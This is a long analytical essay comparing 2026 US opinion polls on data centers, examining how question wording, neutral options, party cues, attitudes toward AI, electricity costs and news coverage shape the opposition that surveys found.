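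The Wisconsin campaign doesn't fit well with the idea that voters follow their candidates. After the August primaries Tiffany, the Republican, attacked Crowley for being too supportive of data centers, and Crowley's campaign replied by pointing to Tiffany's votes in Congress. If Republicans had followed Tiffany, they should have become more skeptical. Instead the share of Republicans who were skeptical fell from 64% in August to 57% in September, though that drop could be chance. Perhaps Trump's position mattered more to them than Tiffany's, or perhaps few voters noticed the exchange.

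### The national surveys

Marquette's national partisan gap was 17 points in January 2026 and 14 in April. Wisconsin's gap was 15 points in March, about the same as the national gap a few weeks later. Wisconsin's February gap was 13 points wider than the national gap in January, slightly more than sampling error would easily explain. Some of that difference may arise because the Wisconsin surveys cover only registered voters, while the national sample includes all adults. Unregistered adults probably pay less attention to politics and have weaker party loyalties, which would narrow the national gap. The questions also differed, as the Wisconsin one was about data centers in the respondent's own state.

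Marquette ran four more national surveys after April and by early September, and at least two of them covered data centers again. The Marquette Law School Poll reported in its summary of the July 22-29 survey that people "continue to oppose data centers". The next survey, of 1,023 adults on September 2-9, had a margin of error of 3.3 points. Conway (2026), in *New Marquette Law School national survey finds Democrats expand lead*, wrote of its results that "majorities continue to oppose data centers" and think AI will be bad for society.

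Most American adults were still skeptical five months later, assuming that Marquette again used "oppose" to mean that the costs are greater than the benefits. April's result was therefore not a brief reaction to that spring's news. But neither summary gives a percentage, and a majority would still be opposed whether the national share had risen into the high 70s, as it did in Wisconsin, stayed near 69%, or fallen back toward January's 62%. The summaries also leave out party figures, so they don't show whether Republicans and Democrats outside Wisconsin moved apart over the summer.

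## How other polls' questions change the answer

From the spring of 2026 on, most other national polls also found more opposition to data centers than support, but the share opposed varied widely. In August, one poll found that 46% of Americans opposed a data center in their community, while another found that 75% of registered voters did. Most of these pollsters asked whether people wanted data centers built, which Marquette's national question did not. In several polls, most Republicans opposed a data center nearby, but that majority can disappear when respondents are given a neutral option. Republicans were also less opposed to building data centers in the country as a whole than to building them nearby.

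### The polls and their sponsors

An October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, which used a probability panel, is the closest match to Marquette's method. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of Americans opposed new data centers in the United States and more opposed them in their own communities.

Many of the other sponsors have a stake in the subject or a political leaning. Change Research, which polls mostly for Democratic and progressive clients, published *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) in the spring. Its research arm, Embold, conducted the August poll for Heatmap, a climate and energy news outlet, so the two polls are not fully independent. TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) gives Heatmap's sample and results. Navigator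 is a progressive project that also advises on political messages. Its September findings come from Boudreau's *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (2026).

The University of Virginia's National Security Institute surveyed about 3,200 adults for its *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026). In a later overview, *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), the institute argues that national security will depend on data centers and treats public opposition as an obstacle. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, calls data centers "essential infrastructure" in *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026). On the other side, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI regulation, hired the polling company Morning Consult for its *Data Center National Polling* (2026).

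Sponsors choose a poll's questions and decide which answers to add together. ARI's lead finding, that 71% of voters want stronger rules or limits on construction, combines people who see benefits in data centers with people who think the costs are greater. A sponsor's interest doesn't make its numbers wrong, however. ITIF wants more data centers and still published a poll in which they ranked last among ten kinds of development, as Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026) reported.

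The table also includes a January poll by POLITICO and the firm Public First, which later ran ITIF's poll too. Its results are in Plautz and Marshall (2026), in *What do people know about data centers?*

| Poll | Date (2026) | Sample | Question | Answers | Result | By party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLITICO | Jan. 16-19 | 2,093 adults | A data center within three miles of home | Support, oppose or neither | 37% support, 28% oppose, 36% neither | Similar in both parties |
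| Change Research | April 3-7 | 2,702 registered voters | Building in the US, locally and near home | Support or oppose; about 10% did neither | 53% oppose in the US, 65% locally, 73-74% near home | Locally, 53-55% of Republicans and 73-76% of Democrats oppose |
| UVA National Security Institute | June | About 3,200 adults | A local data center for AI | Favor or oppose, strongly or somewhat; no opinion | 65% oppose | Majorities of both parties oppose |
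| ARI | July 17-19 | 2,202 registered voters | Which view comes closest | Three statements; not sure | 42% benefits with stronger rules, 29% costs greater, 14% support building, 15% not sure | — |
| Heatmap | Mid-August | 2,045 registered voters | A data center near their community | Support or oppose, strongly or somewhat | 75% oppose | — |
| ITIF | August | Americans | A data center in their community | Support or oppose; 28% did neither | 46% oppose, 26% support | — |
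| Navigator | September | Americans | A data center in their community | Support or oppose | 58% oppose | 53% of Republicans and 63% of Democrats oppose |
| ABC News | October | Americans | New data centers in the US and locally | Support or oppose | About two-thirds oppose in the US, more locally | — |

### In the country or near home

People object more to a data center near their own home than to data centers in general. Change Research has asked about both since March 2025. Each cell below gives the share of voters in support, then the share opposed.

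| | March 2025 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the United States | 65% / 14% | 45% / 42% | 36% / 53% |
| In the local area | 51% / 26% | 36% / 52% | 25-26% / 65% |
| On property near home | 37% / 40% | 23% / 64% | 17-18% / 73-74% |

In April, opposition was about 20 points higher for a site near home than for the country. But over the 13 months, people turned against data centers in general. Opposition rose by 39 points for both the country and the local area, and by slightly less for sites near home. If people had simply learned that a project might come to their town, opposition should have risen faster locally than nationally.

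Blue Rose Research, a Democratic firm, asked about this more directly in a March poll. Its report for a climate coalition, *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), found that 8% did not want data centers near themselves and 52% did not want them near anyone. Few of those respondents fit the usual explanation for local resistance, which is that people want a facility built somewhere else. More of Change Research's respondents fit it, perhaps because that firm asked about each location separately and did not make people choose between "not here" and "not anywhere."

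Most polls put opposition to local data centers between 57% and two-thirds. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (2026) reported 61% in a summer survey. YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026) reported nearly two-thirds in late August. YouGov also found that 51% of Americans thought new data centers were bad for the country and 20% thought they were good. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* reported 57% after the November elections.

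A national question can draw more opposition than a local one if the two ask about different things. In June, Reuters and Ipsos asked 4,531 people about the fast pace of data center construction, and Volcovici and Lange reported that only one in three approved. Traders Union's *U.S. voters show resistance to AI data center expansion, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds* put opposition to the rapid pace at 64% and opposition to a data center in the respondent's community at 57%. Someone can think companies are building data centers too fast and still accept one in their community.

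Change Research polled within days of Marquette in April and found that 53% of registered voters opposed building data centers across the country, compared with the 69% in Marquette's poll who said the costs of data centers outweigh the benefits. Part of the difference arises because about a tenth of Change Research's voters took neither side. Excluding them raises the opposed share to 60% (53 ÷ 89), still 9 points below Marquette's figure. The samples also differ, but some people probably think the costs outweigh the benefits and still don't oppose building data centers.

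This group seems to include many Republicans. Marquette found that 62% of Republicans thought the costs of data centers outweighed the benefits. In Change Research's poll, 47% to 52% of Republicans supported building data centers across the country, depending on the version of the question, so at most about half could have opposed it. In April, most Republicans also opposed a data center in their own area, but there was no clear Republican majority against building them nationally. Democrats were skeptical on all three questions, with only 23% to 24% supporting national construction.

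### Does mentioning AI matter?

In April, Change Research tested its question with and without a mention of AI, which Marquette did not do. One version described data centers as powering technologies such as AI, and the other as facilities that store information and process data. With AI mentioned, 55% opposed building them nationally and 35% supported it. Without the mention, 51% opposed it and 37% supported it. If half the sample got each version, the margin of error for the 4-point difference in opposition is also about 4 points. Results on the local and near-home questions were almost the same for both versions.

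The effect is therefore small at most, which is mildly reassuring about Marquette's 69%. But AI could still have influenced the answers, because by April many people may have thought of it as soon as they read "data center," whether or not the question mentioned it.

### When people can stay neutral

The lowest figures for opposition come from polls in which many people took neither side. In POLITICO's January poll, 36% neither supported nor opposed a data center within three miles, more than the 28% who opposed one. About a quarter of respondents didn't know what a data center was or described its main purpose wrongly. Only 21% were very confident in their answers to factual questions about data centers, so many of the 36% probably had no real opinion.

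In ITIF's August poll, 28% of respondents were in the middle, which partly explains why its 46% opposition is so far below Heatmap's 75%. But even among people who took a side, opposition was lower in ITIF's poll, at about 64% (46 ÷ 72), than in Change Research's local question (about 72%) or the University of Virginia's (nearly 80%). ITIF asked about ten kinds of project, and people may judge a data center less harshly when it is one item in a list.

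How pollsters handle uncertain respondents can also change the apparent trend. Navigator found that 32% of Americans opposed a local data center in December 2025 and 58% did in September 2026. Change Research found that 52% of registered voters opposed one in December 2025 and 65% did in April 2026. Both found large increases, but comparing Navigator's December figure with Change Research's April figure would suggest a rise of 33 points in four months, while Change Research's own figure rose 13 points over that period.

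For *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans*, Clark, Halsey and Alvarez (2026) asked 2,187 people in March whether they supported a national ban on data centers. The largest group, 45%, said they were not sure, while 35% supported a ban and 20% opposed one. The researchers then asked everyone who had not supported a national ban about a state ban, and everyone still not in favor about a county ban. The share supporting at least one ban rose to 46% after the state question and 52% after the county question, so it became a majority only after some respondents had three chances to say yes. About 10% of the sample supported a ban but also supported a data center in their county, even though a ban would prevent it.

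The neutral option matters most when judging whether skepticism is bipartisan. Navigator and Change Research both found that slightly more than half of Republicans opposed a local data center. In POLITICO's July poll, however, only 33% of people who had voted for Trump opposed one within three miles, compared with 53% of those who had voted for Kamala Harris, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers, though popularity is low* (2026). Trump voters and Republicans overlap too much for the difference between the groups to explain a gap of about 20 points between the polls. Opposition among Republicans is therefore softer than it appears in polls without a popular middle option, although many of the Trump voters who didn't oppose a data center may have been neutral rather than in favor.

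POLITICO's poll found similar views in both parties in January. *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026) presents the July results as a shift toward more negative and more polarized attitudes. Wisconsin voters' attitudes changed in a similar way, though the parties there had already moved apart by February.

### Three views instead of two

ARI's July poll seems to contradict Marquette's result. In ARI's poll, 29% of voters chose the statement that the costs of data centers outweigh the benefits, compared with Marquette's 69%.

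Marquette's question was a forced choice, while Morning Consult, which ran the poll for ARI, offered three statements and let people say they were not sure. The first statement was that data centers provide benefits but should have to disclose their energy use and follow stronger rules that protect local residents. The second was that the costs outweigh the benefits and communities should limit construction. The third was that data centers provide important benefits and communities should support building them.

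The first statement, which 42% chose, mentions benefits without saying whether they outweigh the costs. A voter who expects a nearby data center to bring some tax revenue and a much higher electricity bill could choose it, and so could one who thinks data centers are well worth having but should disclose how much power they use. In a forced choice like Marquette's, the first voter would say the costs are greater and the second would say the benefits are.

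Choosing the second statement also means agreeing that communities should limit construction, which Marquette's "costs" answer doesn't require. Someone who thinks the costs are greater but prefers rules to limits has no exact match and might well choose the first statement.

Suppose Marquette's two answers had been the only ones available to ARI's respondents. The 29% would say "costs" and the 14% would say "benefits," leaving the 42% who wanted rules and the 15% who were not sure. Depending on how those two groups answered, the total for "costs" could be anywhere from 29% to 86%. If the unsure group split evenly, the total would reach 69% when 77% of the voters who wanted rules said "costs":

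29 + (0.5 × 15) + (0.77 × 42) ≈ 69

That share is large but not implausible. In the same poll, 77% of voters were concerned that data centers would raise electricity bills. Even if everyone outside the group that wanted rules was concerned, at least 45% of that group must have been too, and the true share is probably much higher. But voters can be concerned about bills without thinking that the costs are greater overall, and nobody appears to have asked the same people both questions.

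Both results can therefore be right. Marquette's poll measures which way people lean when they have to weigh data centers as they are. ARI's suggests that many people who lean against them would settle for rules. When ARI's poll asked voters to choose between clear rules and a moratorium on all new data centers, 57% preferred the rules and 23% the moratorium. By this measure, reading Marquette's 69% as the share who want to stop construction would greatly overstate support for a halt. But ARI's wording made the rules attractive, since few people would object to "protections against higher bills."

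### What Trump's name did

A pollster can ask the same people twice, first without a condition and then with it, instead of running a split-sample test. But this draws attention to the change, and some people will answer more favorably the second time just because the second offer is better than the first.

The largest published shift by party comes from POLITICO's January poll. One question asked about a plan to build more data centers in the United States. Half of respondents supported it, including 61% of Trump voters and 49% of Harris voters. The other asked about a push by President Trump to develop AI models by building data centers across the country. Support fell by 21 points among Harris voters, to 28%, and by the same amount among people undecided about how to vote in the midterm elections, from 36% to 15%. It fell by 15 points among women and 12 among men. Plautz and Marshall do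 not say whether Public First assigned people to the two versions at random.

Even if only 300 Harris voters had seen each version, the margin of error for the change would be about 8 points, so chance can't explain the drop. But the second version added mentions of both AI and Trump. In Change Research's test, mentioning AI reduced support by only 2 points, so Trump's name probably accounts for most of the drop.

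This supports the idea that Democrats in Wisconsin turned against data centers partly because Trump supported them. It also means a national poll may find a wider partisan gap if earlier questions reminded people of the president. Marquette's April survey asked about many political subjects, including Trump, though its question on data centers didn't name him.

Even a question that mentioned competition with China did not draw majority support for data centers from Trump or Harris voters. In June, Noble Predictive Insights asked voters whether competing with China was most important or whether the costs of data centers were not worth the strain. Power 107's *Data center opposition more important than competition with China* reported that Trump voters were almost evenly divided, with 41% choosing competition and 44% choosing the costs. Harris voters chose the costs by 63% to 19%. The poll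 had no version of the question that left out China, so it can't show whether mentioning China changed anyone's answer.

### Data centers compared with other projects

Researchers at the University of Virginia ran a clearer experiment, which Cole (2026) describes in *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers*. They randomly assigned each of 809 adults to consider one of four facilities within 10 miles of their home: a data center, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill. People liked the warehouse most and the landfill least, and they opposed the data center more than the nuclear plant.

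With about 200 people per facility, differences of less than roughly 10 points in the share opposed could be due to chance. The warehouse is the most informative comparison because it is also a very large building associated with a technology company. A third of the people who considered a warehouse brought up jobs without prompting, all of them positively. Among those who considered a data center, 15% mentioned jobs, and a fifth of those were skeptical. Cole concludes that the opposition is mostly about AI and distrust rather than the buildings. The random assignment shows that the type of facility matters but not why, because the researchers did not also randomly vary how much people trusted the builder or whether the data center ran AI.

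The result also appears to be recent. In November 2025, a Harvard survey asked 1,000 people to rate four nearby projects on a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) gives averages of 0.51 for a data center, 0.61 for an online retailer's warehouse, 0.57 for a car factory, and 0.37 for a petrochemical plant. About 40% supported a local data center and 32% opposed one, according to Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026). In POLITICO's January poll, a data center had about as much support as a power plant or other electric infrastructure (37% to 36%). By August, data centers had less support than power plants in ITIF's poll, which the same firm conducted.

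In *How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support*, Heering and Voeten tested whether a data center's ownership affects support for it in Germany. They used a conjoint experiment, in which researchers show people descriptions of projects with randomly varied features to estimate how much each feature matters. Germans strongly preferred German or European operators to American or Chinese ones, and the effect was large even compared with those of substantial electricity price increases and different energy sources. But simply raising concerns about digital independence barely increased support for building more data centers. The results suggest that people consider the owner as well as the data center itself, though the preference for domestic owners may explain little of the opposition in the United States, where most of the companies building data centers are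 American.

### Rules, clean power and lower bills

Sponsors with a stake in the issue have found large shifts in opinion when they attach conditions to a project. The AI Policy Institute, which favors stricter AI regulation, polled 1,007 likely voters in June for *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026). Without AI-specific rules, 57% would keep a data center out of their community and 21% would allow it. With safety guardrails, 38% would keep it out and 47% would allow it. These rules concern AI and would not affect a neighbor's water or electricity bill. Some respondents may care that much about AI safety, but others may have reacted to the word "guardrails."

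Without the rules, 63% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans would have barred the data center. The institute also says that 72% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans would accept one with guardrails. Those figures can't come from the same question, because only 47% of all voters would allow the data center in that one. They fit a separate question, in which voters preferred a data center with guardrails to one without rules by 74% to 6%. Voters could choose guardrails in that question without wanting a data center at all.

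The source of electricity also seems to matter. *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* (2026), by the advocacy group Climate Power, reports on 5,428 interviews from early 2026. Supporters of data centers running on clean energy outnumbered opponents by 25 points, while opponents led by 16 points when the data centers ran on fossil fuels. Asking about the two power sources this way invites people to express a view about energy, so the 41-point difference is weak evidence of how they would react to an actual proposal with a mix of both.

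Polls that describe protection from higher bills have produced less consistent results. ARI's poll described a data center that would disclose its electricity use, pay for the infrastructure it needed and go through a public review. Voters preferred to allow it by 58% to 24%. *What's in It for Me?*, from the center-left think tank Third Way, asked about data centers in people's own state that would use no water and pass no electricity costs to customers. Only 43% supported them, and 41% were opposed. Third Way asked whether people supported the data centers. ARI asked whether to let a project proceed once it had met the requirements, and some people would allow that without supporting the project.

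In POLITICO's January poll, adding $10 a month to energy bills cut support for a local data center by half. At $25, 39% of those who had been open to one still supported it, and 48% were opposed. At $50, opposition reached almost 60%. These charges were hypothetical, and people may find it easier to refuse a stated price than to notice a gradual increase on a real bill.

### Paying the neighbors

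Direct benefits can move opinion even more, but the results depend on how the pollster describes the money. In January, the Democratic pollster David Shor found that 31% of voters supported new AI data centers in their community and 44% opposed them. When the question added a 10% cut in property taxes, 59% supported them and 18% opposed them, according to Revolving Door Project's *Support for Data Centers in Shor Supply* (2026). Net support rose by 54 points. The cut would save someone with a $3,000 property tax bill $300 a year.

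People asked for much more when they had to name a price. In June, the University of Virginia asked the 2,642 people who did not already support a local data center how large a one-time tax rebate for every resident would win their support. The median answer was $10,000, rising to $25,000 for households earning $75,000 to $150,000 a year and $50,000 for those earning more. Another 22% would accept only payments above $1 million. The institute estimates that paying $10,000 to everyone in a median-sized county would cost $240 million.

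By October, most voters in another poll said they would refuse any amount of money to accept a data center near them. Heatmap News' *Data Center Developers Can't Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) describes the poll, which asked 2,500 registered voters whether they would accept a one-time cash payment and let them answer that no amount was enough. The median among those who would take the money was again about $10,000. The average was $146,000 because some people entered the maximum of $999,999.

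Opinion may have hardened between June and October, but the offers also differed. A tax rebate negotiated by the local government sounds like a public benefit, while cash from a developer can sound like a bribe. Residents of Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, compared a developer's proposed $10,000 payments to bribes.

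## Why people say the costs are greater

Marquette did not ask people why they thought the costs of data centers outweigh the benefits. In other polls, most opponents cite water, energy and their own communities when asked for their reasons. Franklin, the poll's director, has suggested that the skepticism comes from doubt about AI. That doubt probably helps explain why so many people are skeptical, but hardly explains why more people became skeptical in 2026.

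### Reasons in people's own words

In March, 71% of Americans opposed building an AI data center in their area, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. Forty-eight percent were strongly opposed, including 56% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans. In April, the month of Marquette's survey, Gallup asked members of its panel to explain their views in their own words.

Half of the opponents mentioned the resources that data centers use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. The Washington Times (2026) also reports that 22% of opponents raised quality of life, 20% the cost of living, 16% pollution, 14% economic effects and 14% a generally negative view of AI. Some people gave several reasons, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

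Two-thirds of supporters instead cited economic benefits, and 55% specifically mentioned jobs. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about which effects matter more, since a person can believe that a data center will bring jobs and also strain the water supply.

Gallup asked about a data center in people's own area, which probably brought traffic and water to mind more easily than Marquette's national question did.

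Republicans and Democrats give fairly similar reasons. When the UVA National Security Institute asked an open-ended question in June, "water" and "power" were by far the most common words among opponents in both parties. Democrats used "environment" much more often than Republicans did.

The institute also asked people to rate how much each of five factors, including the development of AI, had influenced them. Close to 80% of supporters and of opponents said that all five had. Far fewer opponents brought up AI in Gallup's open question. The blogger Masley points out that Gallup had a second category, specific concerns about AI, which included 13% of opponents. Between 14% and 27% of opponents mentioned AI, depending on how many fell into both categories.

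Showing people a list of reasons overstates how many care about each one, because people tend to agree that everything on a list matters. An open-ended question understates it, because people write down whatever comes to mind first, which may be what they last heard on the news. The share of opponents for whom AI matters is probably between a quarter and four-fifths, a range too wide to be very useful.

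### Good or bad for what?

Pew Research Center asked about the effects of data centers one at a time. Its questionnaire mentioned AI as just one of several uses, alongside streaming and online banking. *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas* (Pew Research Center, 2026) gives the results from 8,512 adults surveyed in late January. *More Americans now say data centers are negative for the environment* (Kennedy, 2026) covers a second survey of 10,548 adults, which ended on August 9.

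| Effect on | Mostly good, January | Neither, January | Not sure, January | Mostly bad, January | Mostly bad, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 4% | 14% | 17% | 39% | 54% |
| Home energy costs | 6% | 10% | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Quality of life nearby | 6% | 17% | 22% | 30% | 49% |
| Local jobs | 25% | 17% | 17% | 15% | 24% |
| Local tax revenue | 23% | 12% | 27% | 12% | 21% |

The January percentages leave out the quarter of adults who had never heard of data centers, because Pew did not ask them about the effects. If they are counted with the people who were not sure, 42% of adults had no view on the environmental effect and 52% had none on tax revenue.

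In polls taken at about the same time, 62% of adults told Marquette that the costs outweigh the benefits, while no more than 39% told Pew that any single effect was mostly bad. Both results can be right, since one serious harm may be enough to convince someone that the costs are greater. But Marquette's forced choice probably accounts for much of the difference.

In January, more people thought data centers were good for local jobs and tax revenue than thought they were bad. By August that advantage had disappeared, with the "good" and "bad" shares for both effects between 21% and 24% (Pogorelec, 2026, *Americans' views on data centers have turned more negative*). The "good" shares had hardly fallen, so few people seem to have stopped believing in the economic benefits. On balance, the new critics came from people who had been neutral, unsure or unaware in January.

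The January survey also found a large difference by age that Marquette did not find in April. Among adults under 30, 54% said data centers were bad for the environment, compared with 26% of those 65 and older. Marquette's sample may have been too small to detect a moderate difference, or older people may see fewer environmental harms but reach the same overall judgment for other reasons.

### Do people dislike what they don't know?

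Most Americans feel they don't know a lot about data centers, according to CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026). In that June poll, people who felt less informed were less likely to favor a data center in their area, but even those who felt they knew a lot tended not to favor one.

Pew's January results seem to suggest the opposite. Among people who had heard a lot about data centers, 67% said they were bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. The same pattern held for all five effects.

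The two findings are compatible because the pollsters measured different things. People who know almost nothing about data centers can decline to favor one without being able to name any harm it would do, while people who have read a lot about them can name several. Neither finding shows what would happen if more people learned about data centers, since people who already dislike them may be the ones who read about them.

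### Does doubt about AI explain the result?

Franklin told Wisconsin Public Radio that one thing behind the skepticism was "a really strong doubt about artificial intelligence". In April the Marquette Law School Poll found that 70% of adults thought the development of AI was a bad thing for society and 30% thought it was good. Among those who called AI bad, 83% said the costs of data centers were greater. Among those who called it good, 62% said the benefits were greater, which leaves about 38% who said the costs were. Weighting the two groups by size gives the overall result, allowing for rounding:

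(0.70 × 83) + (0.30 × 38) ≈ 69.5

The two groups are 45 points apart, about three times the 14-point partisan gap. So a person's opinion of AI predicts their answer about data centers much better than their party does.

Even if opinion of AI caused the whole 45-point difference, it would not fully explain the majority. If the country were evenly split on AI and each group answered as it did in April, about 60% would still say the costs were greater. That view would lose its majority only if the share calling AI bad fell below about 27%.

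The 45 points may also overstate the effect of opinion about AI, because a correlation does not show which opinion came first. People who blame a data center for their electricity bills may come to think that AI is bad for society. Those who are pessimistic about the economy, or who distrust large companies, might answer both questions negatively. Both versions of Marquette's data center question also mentioned AI, which probably strengthened the correlation.

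A better test is to vary the purpose of the data centers, as ITIF did in its August poll about building more of them in America. For online banking, video streaming and photo storage, 42% were in favor and 24% opposed. For training AI models, 31% were in favor and 33% opposed. Opposition was 14 points higher for AI among people planning to vote Democratic and 5 points higher among people planning to vote Republican. The Republican voters still supported data centers for AI by 46% to 24%.

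This suggests that AI makes data centers less popular, and more so among Democrats. But if the same people rated every purpose, seeing them listed together may have led them to draw a contrast. Merely mentioning AI made less difference in Change Research's April test.

### Opposition rose while views of AI did not

The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked the same questions in February and March and again from mid-June to mid-July. Opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, and support fell from 21% to 14%. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country in the next ten years went from 42% to 39%, a change small enough to be chance. In both surveys, about two-thirds said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

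Annenberg let people say that the effects would be equally positive and negative, and 35% did. Another 39% expected a negative effect, and 18% expected a positive one. Among people who chose either positive or negative, 68% chose negative (39 ÷ 57), almost the same as the 70% in Marquette's forced choice.

Even if doubt about AI did not grow, existing doubt could have contributed to the rise in opposition to data centers. Someone who has disliked AI for years may only recently have learned that companies are building data centers to run it. A pollster could check this by comparing the rise in opposition among people who expect AI to do harm with the rise among everyone else.

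Annenberg's results by level of AI use provide another test. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Yet 64% of nonusers and 60% of heavy users opposed a local data center. If opinion of AI mattered as much as Marquette's 45-point difference suggests, a 25-point difference in opinion of AI should produce a difference of about 11 points in opposition (0.25 × 45). Annenberg found a difference of 4 points, but the margin of error for that difference is between 9 and 10 points, so the true difference could be 11.

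Marquette also found that people who use AI view it less negatively. Of the 61% of adults who had used an AI app in the past month, 60% called AI bad for society, compared with 85% of nonusers. Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to be users (64% and 62%), so AI use does not explain the partisan gap on data centers.

The UVA National Security Institute concludes from its experiment with four kinds of facility that people who judge a data center are really judging the AI industry. Masley argues instead that opponents mostly mean what they say about water, power and noise, and that they got these concerns from years of alarming news stories. Masley thinks many of those stories are wrong and spends time rebutting them, and admits that this makes the explanation a convenient one.

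The evidence suggests that opposition to data centers reflects both attitudes toward AI and concerns about water and power. AI clearly lowers support for data centers in ITIF's poll, but opinion of AI changed too little in 2026 to explain a 12-point rise by itself.

### Electricity bills

In WHYY's *Opposition to data center construction is rising sharply, survey says* (2026), Matt Levendusky, a political scientist who works on the Annenberg surveys, said the rise in opposition may be due to more press coverage and the effect of data centers on electricity bills.

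Rightly or not, 43% of Americans in a Pew survey cited by The Verge Today (2026) called data centers a major reason for rising power costs. But in Gallup's March survey, people who worried about the availability and affordability of energy were only somewhat more likely to oppose a local data center than people who did not, 73% compared with 65%. The difference was much larger for worry about the environment, with 78% of those who worried opposed and 52% of those who did not.

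The Harvard survey of November 2025 had a similar result. About two-thirds of respondents expected a data center to raise local electricity prices, Axios reported, but concerns about quality of life were twice as important in explaining support. Stephen Ansolabehere, the professor who designed the survey, wanted to examine the popular idea that electricity is the main reason for the opposition.

These comparisons may understate how much bills matter. If nearly everyone expects higher prices, that expectation could lower support among both supporters and opponents without predicting which side someone is on. Pew's trend is harder to explain this way. Between January and August, the share saying that data centers are bad for home energy costs rose by 12 points, while the share saying they are bad for quality of life nearby rose by 19. Bills are probably one cause of the rise, but not the main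 one.

### News coverage

The share of adults who had heard a lot about data centers rose from 25% in January to 35% in August, according to Pogorelec, and the share who had heard nothing fell from 25% to 12%.

Pew's January results make it possible to estimate how much this could matter. Suppose that people at each level of attention had answered in August as they did in January. With 35% having heard a lot and 53% a little, the share of all adults saying that data centers are bad for home energy costs would have risen from 38% to about 46%:

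(0.35 × 67) + (0.53 × 42) ≈ 46

The actual figure was 50%, so greater attention could account for about 8 of the 12 points. The same calculation gives about 8 of the 15 points for the environment, but only 6 of the 19 for quality of life. So people who had heard the same amount were also more negative in August than in January, perhaps because the news had become worse.

The estimate assumes that hearing about data centers makes people dislike them, but the link may partly run the other way, with people who dislike data centers hearing more about them. Marquette's February survey in Wisconsin is another reason for caution, since voters who had heard nothing about data centers were as skeptical as those who had heard a lot. Still, news coverage fits the timing better than any other explanation. It also fits the reasons people give, since people with no data center nearby are unlikely to have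 learned about water use any other way.

### Projects nearby

*Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (Hatfield, 2026) reports that more than 3,000 data centers were running in the United States in February and at least 1,500 more were in development. If people turned against data centers because one was coming to their town, opposition should be highest near the projects.

As far as pollsters can tell, opposition depends little on how close people live to a data center. Levendusky told WHYY that people near proposed sites and far from them were equally opposed, and that opposition had spread to places without any organized campaign. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) cites a similar Pew finding from April, that living near an existing or planned data center has little effect on people's views.

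Axios also reports a May poll of 6,872 registered voters by Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI companies. Only 8% of the voters who opposed data centers knew of one near their home. Personal experience therefore can't be the reason for most of the opposition, but it could still have some effect. To tell, we would need to know what share of supporters live near a data center, which could easily be 8% as well.

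Two-thirds of the planned data centers would go in rural areas. Half of rural residents told Pew in August that data centers are bad for the environment, up from 32% in January. That 18-point rise is only slightly larger than the 15-point rise among all adults, so the planned projects may have added a little to a nationwide change.

### Party cues

President Trump's support for data centers can help explain why Democrats are more skeptical than Republicans, since naming him in POLITICO's question sharply reduced support among Harris voters. It does not explain why most Republicans are skeptical too.

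Republicans have moved away from the president's position. Pogorelec reported that the share of Republicans telling Pew that data centers harm quality of life nearby rose from 24% in January to 42% in August. This 18-point rise was close to the 19-point rise among all adults, so Democrats cannot have changed much more than Republicans did. In the same survey, 54% of Republicans said they would be uncomfortable with a new data center in their area.

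Republicans may not have had one clear cue from party leaders. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, imposed a statewide moratorium in August. Levendusky noted that Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, was on the same side of the issue as the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. A Republican who disliked data centers could find prominent Republicans who agreed.

### Distrust of technology companies

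Spotlight PA (2026) suggests that national feelings about the people behind the data center boom, including Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, may be adding to local complaints, whatever the place or party. Marquette's ratings of two companies give this idea mixed support. In the poll, 56% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats viewed Google favorably, while 31% of Republicans and 24% of Democrats viewed Meta favorably. Opinions of both companies differ much less by party than opinions of data centers do, so they cannot explain much of the partisan gap.

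Negative views of tech companies might help explain why skepticism is so common in both parties, but people can evidently object to a company's data centers without disliking the company. Masley argues this from other polls, in which only 5% of Americans strongly disapproved of Google, 7% of Microsoft and 8% of Amazon. Amazon's warehouses are also popular. The argument is weaker for Meta. Masley cites a poll in which more people liked Facebook than disliked it, but Marquette found that far more people disliked Meta than liked it.

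Cole attributes the opposition partly to distrust of developers, large technology companies and the federal government. Someone who likes Google's products and uses them every day may still doubt a developer who says that a new data center will not raise the water bill.

This kind of distrust could explain why reassurance works so poorly. *The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that facts about the costs and benefits persuade only a few percent of people, and concludes that physical effects on the community were never the real objection. But people who do worry about water would be just as hard to persuade if they didn't believe the person giving them the facts.

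## What studies find about the actual costs and benefits

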